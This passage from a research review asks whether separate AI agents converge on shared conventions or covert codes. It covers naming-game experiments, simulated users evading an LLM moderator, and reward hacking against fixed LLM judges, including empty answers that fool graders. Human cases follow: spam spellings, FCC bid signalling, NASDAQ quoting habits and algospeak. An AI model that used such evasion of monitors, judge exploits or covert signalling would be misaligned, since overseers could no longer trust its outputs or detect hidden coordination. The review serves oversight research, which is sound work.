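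Some agents have more influence than others even when none is stubborn. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed eight agents each of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model's agents started with a memory filled with that model's own nonsense word, and the agents had no instruction to agree. In all seven families tested, the strongest model's word won most often. With only two models, the stronger one's word won 67% to 83% of the time. When three models of similar size came from different families, their words won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is close to chance.

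Minegishi and colleagues suggest that stronger models keep repeating whichever word is most common in their memory, so they are slower to give up their own word. If so, one capable model could spread its habits to a mixed group of agents. An investigator who found the whole group using the same word might then wrongly conclude that several models had arrived at it independently.

### Do the models just know how the game ends?

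Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the naming-game results may reflect training data about such experiments. They gave the instructions to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one option.

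In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models played as if they had only one partner. If every agent kept using the letter that first succeeded, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. The committed minorities also succeeded, which they couldn't have done if the agents were following a script and ignoring their partners.

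The reply is convincing about population-wide agreement, although knowledge of coordination games may still help. The criticism matters less to whether separate populations choose the same letter. Knowing that players should settle on one letter doesn't determine which letter they choose, so it can't explain why all 40 populations chose M.

Bin Tareaf found a more specific problem in his own experiment. Ten of his twelve models formed conventions, but in five of them, agents chose the same name in all of the first twenty meetings, and it was always the first name in the list. Every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, so these agents were matching without learning anything from each other. When he gave each agent its own order, the five models took 75 to 129 meetings to form a convention, up from 50, the earliest point at which his test could detect one. He concluded that the agents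 did negotiate, but also shared a preference for particular names.

Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so this problem doesn't affect their results. But it could easily arise among deployed agents that all read the same file or menu. Other details of presentation can matter as much. When Bin Tareaf described the agents' persona in a table instead of a sentence, Phi-3 populations went from forming a convention 90% of the time to never forming one.

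### Simulated users under an automated supervisor

*Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that, unlike players in the naming game, have to hide what they are saying from a monitor. Agents playing social media users had to exchange information on a forbidden subject while a supervisor checked their messages. The supervisor combined a keyword filter with GPT-3.5, and the users ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In two of the three scenarios, a violation ended the conversation. The users then learned the reason and could change their wording in the next round.

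The main measures were how long a conversation lasted before the supervisor stopped it and how accurately the users understood each other. Both generally improved over the rounds. In a game about secret numbers, GPT-4 users lasted as long by round 7 as GPT-3.5 users did by round 17. But the secret numbers were 58 and 32 throughout, so the users may have become better at conveying those two numbers without developing a way to convey others.

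A follow-up study, *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), avoided this by choosing new information in every round. It ran 15 separate trials of 50 rounds for each condition, with four models as users and GPT-4o mini as the supervisor. Conversations again became longer and more accurate, though with many ups and downs, and GPT-4o did best overall. Accuracy stayed low when the users conveyed a four-digit password and was higher when they arranged an illegal pet sale. Guessing could explain part of that difference, because a listener who knew the possible answers would guess one digit in ten correctly, but one in three for details such as the time and place of the sale.

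The 15 trials per condition could be used to check whether separate pairs arrived at the same substitutions. But the reported scores are averages across trials, which would be the same whether all 15 pairs had adopted one substitution or each had found its own. The study also measured how varied the vocabulary was, but two pairs can have equally varied vocabularies with no substitutions in common. A direct test would classify the substitutions in each trial, or give one trial's messages to a listener from another.

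Some indirect evidence suggests that outsiders could understand the agents' wording. Forty people read a sample of successful GPT-4o conversations, knowing that they came from a moderated setting. Their average ratings were at least 3.4 on a five-point scale for most measures, including how easily they grasped the implied meaning. In the 2024 study, agents likewise kept to ordinary human language unless told otherwise. Wording that outsiders can follow probably relies on common associations, so agents from another trial might also understand it. A more capable monitor might understand it too, in which case the wording would evade only one weak supervisor and would not be a covert convention.

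### Why partners can agree and strangers can't

When the members of a pair or closed population reach agreement, they show that they can develop a shared convention under the conditions of the experiment. As in the game of ten levers, this is little evidence about whether they would match strangers. Researchers can find that out by comparing the population with others, but not by observing it for longer.

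Dineen and colleagues report in *Despite Instructions* (2026) that pairs of agents in games without a monitor came to share private meanings, partly from expectations held before contact and partly from feedback. Other instances of the same model may have the same expectations, so meanings based on those expectations could carry over to a new partner, but meanings that depend on feedback are available only to agents that received that feedback.

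Researchers can measure how private a pair's language is by having an outsider reword the messages. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test on two models trained together, one that describes a neural network's internal activity in words and one that reconstructs the activity from the description. When an outside model rewrote the descriptions in plain English, the reconstructions were nearly as good, so most of the meaning didn't depend on a private dialect. The researchers had expected the pair to develop one. This pair had no monitor to evade, and a pair with a reason to hide its meaning could behave differently.

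A newcomer can quickly learn even an arbitrary convention. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history that joins a population using the letter M has about an even chance of matching in its first meeting. Given how such agents respond to one success or failure, it would match about 97% of the time in its second. A code would take more meetings to learn than a single letter. Still, two groups that have exchanged even a few members or messages may share a convention because one learned it from the other. An investigator would need records from before their first contact to count their agreement as independent convergence.

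## Many models trained against one fixed judge

Researchers can isolate models more strictly by training them separately against the same judge, an automated grader that gives each output a score or a pass/fail verdict. The models never interact, so they can't copy each other, and the judge acts as the monitor during training. A model is reward hacking when it learns to produce outputs that the judge mistakenly rates highly, and each such mistake is a possible exploit.

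The ideal experiment would train many models with different designs and training data against one judge, then count how often two of them learn the same exploit. No published study appears to have done this. The closest one compares separate runs of one small model.

### Which exploit a run finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A language-model judge compared its answers with the correct ones and supplied the only reward. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, which contain no mathematics but which some judges accept. They expected each run to exploit first whichever kind earned rewards fastest at the start. That rate, which they call exposure, is

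$$E = N \cdot p \cdot a,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256), $p$ the share of the model's answers that are of this kind, and $a$ the share of those that the judge accepts. In one run, the model produced pattern A in 2.13% of its answers and pattern B in 0.59%. The judge accepted A 61% of the time and B 90%. Exposure was therefore 3.3 for A and 1.4 for B, and the model exploited A first, even though B fooled the judge more often.

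The unmodified model produced only 19 empty answers in 174,760 and found no exploit in 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore mixed the patterns into its earlier fine-tuning data, in different proportions for different runs. Of the 33 main runs, which used seven judges, 12 led to an exploit. In all 12, the first exploit was the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone would have predicted it in six of them, and how often the model produced each pattern at the start would have predicted it in two. A fixed judge therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself. In three runs against the same judge, with different starting frequencies, the pattern that the judge accepted most often became the exploit only once.

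The best evidence on convergence comes from three more pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair had the same judge and the same two added patterns, in the same proportions, but different random seeds.

| Patterns added | First exploit in each run | Leading exploit after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, A | A, B |
| C and D | C, C | D, D |
| B and E | B, B | B, B |

All three pairs agreed on the first exploit. This is weak evidence, because it would happen one time in eight if each run picked one of its two patterns at random. Lyu and colleagues had also chosen the proportions to give one pattern a clear lead, with two to four times the exposure of the other. If exposure were nearly equal, different runs could easily exploit different patterns first.

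One pair of runs then diverged. Once one exploit fills most of a model's answers, a second can gain on it only if the judge accepts the second more often and the model still produces it. The judge accepted B more often than A in both runs, but in one of them the model had already stopped producing B. Across the study, a second exploit appeared in six runs, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Longer training may therefore lead separate runs to the exploit the judge accepts most often, unless their models have stopped producing it.

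When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the original exploit in two repeated runs, both runs moved to another exploit, much as a filter moves agents down a shared list of preferences. The new exploits appeared only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. One run moved to the remaining pattern with the highest exposure, and the other to the one with the third highest.

### Why training favours a judge's broad errors

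A fixed judge treats similar answers in much the same way whichever model wrote them, so any model can exploit its errors. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show why models don't learn to exploit all of these errors equally. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the judge accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They kept this error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

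At the start, about 13% of the probability of an accepted answer belonged to the wrong one. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared one, the share ended at 16% on average. The difference arises because the network uses the same weights for every problem. Each problem on which the judge accepts a wrong answer pushes that answer up on the others too, and each problem on which the judge rejects it pushes it down. In a simplified version of the model, the net push is roughly proportional to

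$$u - V,$$

where $u$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the wrong answer and $V$ is the share of the model's current answers that pass. An error that works on 60% of problems would grow while the model passes 40% of the time, and shrink once it passes 80%. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own separate weights, the effect of sharing disappeared.

A judge probably has far fewer errors that can be exploited on most problems than errors that can be exploited on only one or two. If training favours the broad ones, there are fewer exploits for separate models to learn. In the 24 core runs by Lyu and colleagues, the nine exploits that took hold belonged to only four of the 14 kinds, although the researchers had rotated which kinds the model started with.

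Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a widespread flaw in LLM judges by accident. One of their training runs collapsed, and the model began to answer every problem with one of a few short, empty phrases that its judge accepted. The researchers then tried ten such inputs on a range of judges. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the collapsed run, accepted them 51% of the time on average, compared with 66% for Llama 3 70B, 10% for GPT-4o and less than 1% for Claude 4. So the phrases also worked on some, but not all, of the judges that had played no part in the training. This was a single run, so it doesn't show whether a second model would have settled on the same phrases. Models trained against monitors of their written reasoning can also learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

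Such errors can be repaired. Zhao and colleagues retrained two judges with 20,000 extra examples of empty openings marked as wrong, and the judges then accepted almost none of the ten inputs. Among the newer judges that Lyu and colleagues examined, one accepted essentially a single pattern but did so on 85% of problems, and another accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems. A judge with one large error left may produce more convergence than a judge with many, because every model that exploits that error has to use the same pattern.

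Different judges also share some errors, so models could find the same exploit without having the same judge. Much of the evidence concerns reward models, networks trained to score answers as people would. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that training against several reward models almost always gives better results than training against one, which suggests that reward models don't share all their errors. But *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes five kinds of exploit that still worked against a group of reward models because every one of them gave the exploits high scores. In one task, all the models trained against these judges found "simple and similar strategies" for earning high scores.

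Common training seems to be one source of the shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) found that groups of reward models hold up better when their training differs from the first stage onwards than when it differs only in the last stage. Shared errors also occur outside reward models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. However, *HARVE* (2026) found weaknesses in all eight reward models it tested, but often in different categories.

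### Inputs that fool more than one image classifier

Research on image classifiers offers an older explanation of shared errors. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. These examples often transfer, meaning an image made to fool one classifier also fools another trained separately.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many of these errors two networks share. They looked for independent directions in which an image could be changed to fool a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. With two simple networks, an average of 44 directions per image fooled the first, and 25 of those also fooled the second. With two convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, about 2 of 15 also fooled the second. The most efficient single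 change transferred much better, fooling the second convolutional network 68% of the time. Optimization is usually a search for efficient changes, so it may find shared errors more often than the count of directions suggests.

Tramèr and colleagues traced transfer to the boundaries that classifiers draw between categories. The boundaries of two models were usually closer to each other than to the images, so a change large enough to cross one tended to cross the other. But they also built a set of digit images on which two types of classifier were both accurate and easy to fool, yet adversarial examples failed to transfer between them.

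In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the errors come from the data, which would explain why separate training leads to such similar boundaries. Images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the label. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use them, and so will any other classifier trained on similar images. Altering those patterns can therefore fool both.

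Later work has qualified these findings. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) confirmed that changes to an image transfer between classifiers, but found little or no transfer when the researchers instead changed a network's internal representation of the image. Networks can thus react alike to the same input while encoding it differently. The cause is also still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, based on the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons.

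These experiments test one altered input on several classifiers, which is the reverse of many agents facing one monitor. They show that separately trained classifiers can share a systematic error, but not that several optimizers working against one classifier would all arrive at that error.

### Why separate runs still differ

Random starts can affect whether a run adopts an exploit, even when every run has the same one available. Li and colleagues repeated the version with one shared wrong answer ten times. The wrong answer's final share was 2% in one run, 56% in another and between 6% and 22% in the rest. Tripling the learning rate, which makes each training step larger, raised the share well above its starting level in all ten runs. So a change in the training settings can lead every run to adopt an exploit that few would otherwise adopt.

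Training data affects which of a judge's errors a model learns to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge one known bias at a time and trained a model against that judge. They tried four biases on each of two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations, starting between training steps 68 and 478. It exploited two biases on both tasks, after a similar number of steps on each. It exploited a third only when following instructions or only when answering health questions, and the fourth only on the other task. Exploits started earlier when the behaviour that the judge favoured tended to occur in good answers anyway, because ordinary learning then reinforced it too.

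Difficulty also matters. Lyu and colleagues observed exploits only on hard problems. A model that usually fails gains much more from an empty answer that passes than a model that usually succeeds. Two agents under the same monitor might therefore behave differently just because one has harder tasks.

Starting from a different model can also lead to a different exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained one Llama model and two Qwen models against the same judges. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, all three models over-optimized, meaning that the training judge's scores kept rising while a stronger reference judge's scores fell. The models converged on this outcome, but whether they used the same exploit can't be determined from the scores.

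The difference was clearer with judges that reasoned before scoring. The Llama model developed an elaborate exploit that also earned high scores from the reference judge and from GPT-4.1. The two Qwen models didn't reach the same level, and Liu and colleagues suspect the starting model was the reason. The Llama model used its strategy consistently in the 100 outputs they inspected, but those all came from one training run, so they count as a single discovery.

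Exploits of the same general kind can differ. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists overlong answers and flattery among the main forms of reward hacking in language models, but two models that both flatter a judge may use quite different words. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that studies report how many independent runs they made and how they decided what counted as an exploit. It also cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a related model with further reinforcement learning, used them 13.9% of the time.

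Models may also differ in whether they use an exploit at all. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed the same shortcut in a word game for five models. Two always took it when it was in plain view and never when it was harder to find, while results for the other three were less clear-cut. The game had only one shortcut, so the models couldn't have diverged by choosing different ones.

### Whether another model can read a shared exploit

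Many models can share an exploit without using it to communicate. A model that gives the same empty answer to every problem conveys nothing about the problem. Even if two runs found the same two accepted answers and used them to mean yes and no, the answer that meant yes in one run could mean no in the other, as with the agents that wrote "blue" and "red".

A shared exploit could more easily reveal where a model came from. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the unmodified model produced empty answers about once in 9,200 attempts. If a model trained against a weak judge did so half the time, a single empty answer would be about 4,600 times as likely from the trained model as from the unmodified one. An agent that knew this could recognise others with a similar history, and so could an investigator. The researchers' simple detectors easily picked out these answers.

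For signals with more content, the best evidence is an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered ordinary images slightly until a classifier gave each one a chosen wrong label. For example, a picture might still look like a dog to a person while the classifier labelled it a cat. They then trained a new network on the altered images with the wrong labels, and it still did well on unaltered images. The faint changes carried information about the labels that a network could learn to use without ever seeing the originals.

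The new network could learn what the changes meant from thousands of labelled examples. People could also make some sense of such changes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they did better than chance.

A covert convention also requires the intended reader to understand something that the monitor misses. When an exploit transfers from one judge to another, the second judge makes the same mistake as the first and gives a bad answer a good score, without discovering any hidden message. Showing that an exploit works as a signal would require a cross-play test in which a model from a separate run recovered information that the judge could not. None of the training experiments described here included such a test.

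## Spam, cash reporting and auction bids

People faced shared filters and regulators long before AI agents did, and some left records detailed enough to trace how they came to act alike. Spammers, bank customers, bidders for radio licences and stock dealers can all behave more uniformly than chance would predict. This happens in different ways, and only the bidders seem to have been sending each other messages.

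### Many possible spellings, few in use

In the 2000s, much of the spam advertising Viagra misspelled the name, presumably to get past filters that looked for it. American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007) describes Rob Cockerham's attempt to count the possible spellings. Swapping letters for similar-looking characters gave him 62,424. He then allowed any of 192 characters in each of seven gaps, which raised the total to about 600 quintillion. Most of these are unreadable, but Brian Hayes, who wrote the article, thought even a cautious count would leave at least a million.

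Hayes read about 10,000 spam messages and found 113 spellings of "Viagra". He then searched for those spellings in all 88,324 spam messages he had received over three years. The correct spelling was the most common. "V1agra" appeared more than 400 times, and only a few spellings appeared just once.

If each sender had chosen at random from a million spellings, two senders would almost never have picked the same one, so something narrowed the choice. It may have been a shared prior, since a spelling has to make sense to a recipient who has never seen it before, and the digit 1 looks like the letter *i* to nearly everyone. But Hayes also noticed that a spelling typically arrived in bunches for a few months and then stopped, and that different spellings tended to come and go together. He inferred that most of the drug spam came from a few people, in which case 400 copies of "V1agra" may reflect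 only one or two decisions.

A popular misspelling in spam isn't a convention in Lewis's sense either. A spammer needs the recipient to understand it but gains nothing when other spammers use it, and may lose if the filter learns to recognise it from their messages.

### One supplier behind many messages

Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, in *Spamcraft* (2009), observed spam at its source by infiltrating the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers that sent spam for its operators, and collecting its instructions over most of a year. Each computer received templates, lists of addresses, and "dictionaries" of words and phrases to insert into the templates. The messages therefore varied from one recipient to the next, although the owners of the infected computers had chosen none of the text.

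The researchers identified 94 types of campaign, nearly half of which used a single template. The largest advertised drugs, and the researchers collected 4.1 million copies of its templates, almost 70,000 of them different. But these contained only ten different message bodies, and most of the variation was in a number in the header. The campaign would therefore look extremely varied to an investigator who counted templates, but almost uniform to one who counted message bodies.

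Tens of thousands of computers sent the same sales pitch because they had all received it from the same place, but to someone who saw only the messages, they would have seemed to arrive at it independently. Ten thousand instances of one model would give the same impression if they all started with the same evasion in their weights or the same sentence in their instructions.

Language models make this kind of inference harder. A sender can have a model write every message from scratch, so messages from one campaign need not share a template. Unrelated senders who use the same model may also get similar text, much as the models' metaphors for time were mostly rivers. Hayes could reasonably treat an odd, repeated spelling as a sign of a common sender, but similarity between messages written by a popular model may show only that the senders use the same model.

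### How spam changed after filters caught up

Longer records show what senders did when filters changed. Several studies used SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of tests, each of which detects one technique for constructing a message. In 2006 Pu and Webb tracked how often spam matched 495 of these tests. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from South Africa and reported both sets of results. In the original study, 48% of the techniques died out, 13% persisted, and 39% varied too much to classify or showed mixed trends. In the repeat, the figures were 51%, 31% and 18%.

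The two extinction figures agree less than they seem to. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman created their own. These also counted a technique as extinct if it was consistently absent, so their 51% may include techniques that were never common in their sample.

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), tested the filter's influence more directly. They ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. This let them compare how common a technique was before and after the filter began to detect it. Most became less common. For example, subject lines in capital letters fell from 13% of spam to 1%. But some spread despite detection, such as illegal characters in subject lines, which rose from 1% to 5%.

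Some of the falls would probably have happened anyway, because developers write rules for whatever is common at the time, and a technique at its peak is likely to decline. Still, every set of rules except the latest lost effectiveness after its release, which fits the view that senders were reacting to the rules.

Spammers didn't all react to new filter rules at once. About 60% of the spam from 2010 matched the newest rules best, and the rest matched an older version better. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders were still using old bulk-mail software or still believed that the old methods worked. Shared tools can keep people's methods alike long after they have a reason to change. The adaptive filter therefore didn't produce the even spread of techniques expected in a simple game between well-informed players.

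### Amounts just below a published limit

People can also converge because they all know the same rule. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, so anyone who wants to avoid a report knows to stay at or below that amount without copying anyone else. Unconnected people therefore tend to choose amounts in the same range, even though splitting up cash to avoid the report is a crime and banks look for suspicious patterns of smaller deposits.

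Economists call such a cluster bunching, and they developed ways to measure it mainly for studying taxes. They use amounts further from the limit to estimate how many people would have been just below it without the rule, then compare that estimate with the actual number. Suppose that a bank would have had 800 deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 without the rule, and 600 between $10,000 and $11,000. It actually has 1,200 and 250. The excess below the limit, as a share of the expected number, is

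$$b = \frac{1200-800}{800} = 0.5.$$

The 350 deposits missing from the higher range would account for most of the 400 extra ones, and the rest could come from larger sums that customers reduced or split. On these figures, the rule explains 400 of the 1,200 deposits just below the limit, so an investigator who treated them all as evasion would be wrong about two-thirds of them.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed baseline. People like round numbers, so $9,500 would be a popular deposit under any rule, and it should be compared with amounts such as $8,500. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2017) examine the general problem in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*. When a tax rate changes at some income, a cluster of people at that income isn't enough to tell whether they responded strongly to the change or whether many of them would have earned about that much anyway. When the researchers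 revisited the method's original application with weaker assumptions about the baseline, they got noticeably different estimates.

An AI agent that knows it needs approval for purchases above $500 is in a similar position. If many instances spend $499, they may have done so without contact or regard for what the others spend. A developer could test the limit's influence by hiding it from some instances or changing it. Instances that respond to the rule should adjust their spending when the limit changes, while those that copy an amount from an old log should stay at $499, but neither pattern alone would show a convention.

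### Bids that named a market

In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, began an auction of 1,479 licences for wireless services, three in each of 493 numbered markets. All the licences were on sale at once, and the auction ran for 275 rounds. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. Companies could bid any whole number of dollars above a minimum, so on a bid of several hundred thousand dollars they could choose the last three digits at almost no cost.

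In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) describe how some bidders apparently used those digits. US West and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). In round 59, US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the highest bid, $287,000, since round 24. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back. It then bid for Rochester again, and US West responded with a bid of $62,378 for another of McLeod's markets. McLeod did not bid for Rochester again, and US West won it.

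Cramton and Schwartz had advised the Department of Justice on the case. They wrote a program to search all 23,157 bids for signs of retaliation, which found 559 candidates from round 40 onwards. They checked these by hand and confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 of which included a market number. Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly. The researchers caution that the evidence is circumstantial and the apparent signals may be coincidences.

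A market number at the end of a bid is weak evidence of a signal by itself, because 493 of the thousand possible three-digit endings were market numbers. The bidder NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011, which was also a market number, but Cramton and Schwartz take this to be a signature. Another 1,551 bids ended in 1, probably because companies were trying to beat a rival's round figure by a dollar. Those companies weren't sending a message, and they could have arrived at the same trick separately. US West's bids are harder to explain innocently because the final digits matched the number of the market in dispute, and the bids raised the price for the rival in that dispute.

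There is also evidence that a rival understood such bids. High Plains was competing with Mercury PCS for Amarillo and Lubbock in Texas. In November 1996, according to an FCC order, it complained that Mercury was ending bids in those markets with 264, the number for Lubbock, and 013, the number for Amarillo. High Plains took this as a warning to stop bidding. This is close to a successful cross-play test, because High Plains didn't need a secret key or practice with Mercury to understand the bids. The FCC had already given every market a number.

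But the FCC could read its own numbers as easily as High Plains could, so the code did not stay covert for long. In *Mercury PCS II, LLC* (1997), the FCC found Mercury apparently liable for a $650,000 penalty over the digits. Mercury contested the penalty, and its lawyer argued that many other bidders "did the same thing in the same way", according to RCR Wireless News' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*.

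If he was right, the other bidders may have come up with the code separately, since the list of market numbers made it easy to invent. But everyone could see everyone else's bids in the published results, so they could also have easily copied it. We can't tell from the auction which happened.

The digits may not have mattered much to the outcome. Bidders won the disputed licence soon afterwards about half the time with or without a market number (12 of 23 bouts with one, 7 of 14 without). A sudden bid on a rival's licence can be a clear enough threat on its own. The FCC later made bidders choose from nine fixed increments, which removed the free digits, but bidders could still retaliate. Similarly, a monitor that closes one channel may leave the message intact if the circumstances already convey most of it.

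### The missing odd eighths

The behavior of stock dealers on NASDAQ, an American stock market, is harder to explain because they used no code. In the early 1990s they quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. If each eighth had been equally common, half the quotes would have ended in an odd eighth, such as 1/8 or 3/8. Yet Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found almost no odd-eighth quotes for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple.

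The habit was profitable because dealers earn the spread, the gap between the price at which they buy a stock and the higher price at which they sell it. The smallest possible spread is 12.5 cents when dealers use all the eighths, but 25 cents when they use only the even ones. Christie and Schultz found that trading activity and the other factors thought to affect spreads couldn't explain the missing quotes, and they raised the possibility that dealers were implicitly colluding.

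Newspapers reported this on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that average spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple followed on the next trading day.

Other economists argued that dealers could have avoided odd eighths without colluding. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) attributes the pattern to preference trading, in which a broker sends orders to a chosen dealer even if another dealer was first to quote the best price. A dealer who narrows the spread may then attract little extra business. Each dealer could keep a wide spread for this same reason, much as separate bank customers respond to the same reporting limit. The article also reports that the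 stocks' economic characteristics explain how often different fractions appeared.

Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, combined the two accounts. In their model, a minimum price step can keep competition from driving spreads down to the dealers' costs, and dealers can coordinate on wider spreads by avoiding odd steps and quoting only in even eighths.

Several later findings help separate these explanations. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, followed stocks that moved from NASDAQ to another exchange. Spreads fell immediately and sharply for stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, but not for the others. Something about NASDAQ, not just the stocks, must therefore have kept those spreads wide. This doesn't rule out preference trading, because a stock that leaves NASDAQ also leaves NASDAQ's trading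 arrangements. Barclay disclosed that he was a consultant to investors suing the dealers.

The sudden changes are harder to explain by structure alone, since NASDAQ's structure didn't change overnight on 27 May. Events other than bad publicity could also set off a switch. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, studied 67 stocks whose dealers began to use odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. The switch often took a day or less. So dealers had a workable alternative and could adopt or abandon it together, as Lewis's definition of a convention requires.

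Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) examined whether fear of retaliation might have helped sustain such a convention. Dealers' names normally appeared beside their quotes, so others could harass a dealer who narrowed the spread or refuse to trade with that dealer. Some electronic systems allowed anonymous quotes. If dealers feared retaliation, they should have used odd price steps more often when quoting anonymously, and the evidence was consistent with that prediction.

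These findings make a convention more likely than separate habits, but they don't show how it began. Dealers who watched one another's quotes every day could have copied the practice without discussing it. They also didn't need to hide individual quotes. Regulators could see all the prices, but the pattern became obvious only when someone counted the fractions.

### What made coordination possible

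The cash reporting limit shows that a fixed rule everyone knows is enough to produce similar behaviour. Bank customers can act alike without meeting or benefiting from each other's choices. Spam filters gave senders much less to converge on, because the filters changed and senders couldn't see all their rules. The clearest uniformity in spam came from shared suppliers and tools.

To communicate, people also needed a reference that already meant the same thing to everyone. The bidders had a numbered list of markets, so they didn't have to agree on one of many possible codes. The dealers had an even simpler reference, odd and even numbers. Both references were part of the system people were already using, so nobody had to distribute them secretly. AI agents often have similar references, such as ticket numbers, file names or the order of items in a shared menu. A monitor can read these too,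 so a code based on them would be covert only if the monitor failed to connect the reference with the message.

Repeated contact gave bidders and dealers a reason to follow their conventions. A bidder could retaliate against a rival many times during the auction, and dealers would meet again the next day. An agent instance that runs once and keeps no memory can't punish or reward anyone later. Such instances may cluster below a limit, as bank customers do, but they have less reason to maintain the kind of restraint that NASDAQ's dealers showed.

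### The conventions nobody noticed

Researchers can study only the conventions that someone noticed, and these are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 100 covert practices are shared across a whole market and another 100 are each confined to a small group. If investigators find 40 of the market-wide practices and 4 of the others, 91% of the known practices will be market-wide, although the true share is half. Researchers who rely on the known practices will then greatly overestimate convergence.

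The spam studies have this problem because they detect a technique only when it matches a rule. Calais Guerra and colleagues concluded that SpamAssassin's developers mainly wrote rules for types of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. Even the best version of the filter caught no more than a third of one group of messages, which made up about 11% of the collection. Most of these messages dated from before 2002, and the researchers suspect that the rules against them had disappeared once such messages became rare.

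In the auction study, the bias also affects which signals count as successful. Cramton and Schwartz note that bids with market numbers were easier to find than other retaliation. They often had to treat it as a coincidence when a rival gave up after a single retaliatory bid with no market number, and they recognised that this could exclude the signals that worked fastest. Companies that understood each other perfectly might also have left no evidence.

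The known cases therefore probably overstate how widely people share covert conventions and understate how well they can hide them. Investigators can reduce this bias by starting from complete records instead of complaints or alarms. Cramton and Schwartz searched every bid, Christie and Schultz counted ordinary quotes, and Kreibich and colleagues collected spammers' instructions before any filter had sorted the results. For AI agents, this would mean sampling the messages a monitor passed as well as those it blocked. Complete records still have limits, because investigators must decide which patterns to look for.

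## Coded words under content moderation

Algospeak (from "algorithm" and "speak") refers to the altered spellings and substitute words people use when they expect a platform to suppress the ordinary ones. Well-known examples are "unalive" for "dead" or "kill", "seggs" for "sex" and "accountant" for "sex worker". Unlike a spam message, which only has to make sense once to a stranger, social media posts reach many of the same readers day after day, so a substitute word can catch on until writers and readers both expect it.

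A platform may delete a post, ban its author or quietly show the post to fewer people, which users call shadow-banning. Unlike a spammer, a user gains when others adopt the same coded word, because more readers then understand it. Algospeak is therefore closer to a convention in Lewis's sense than spammers' spellings of "Viagra" were.

### What TikTok creators said

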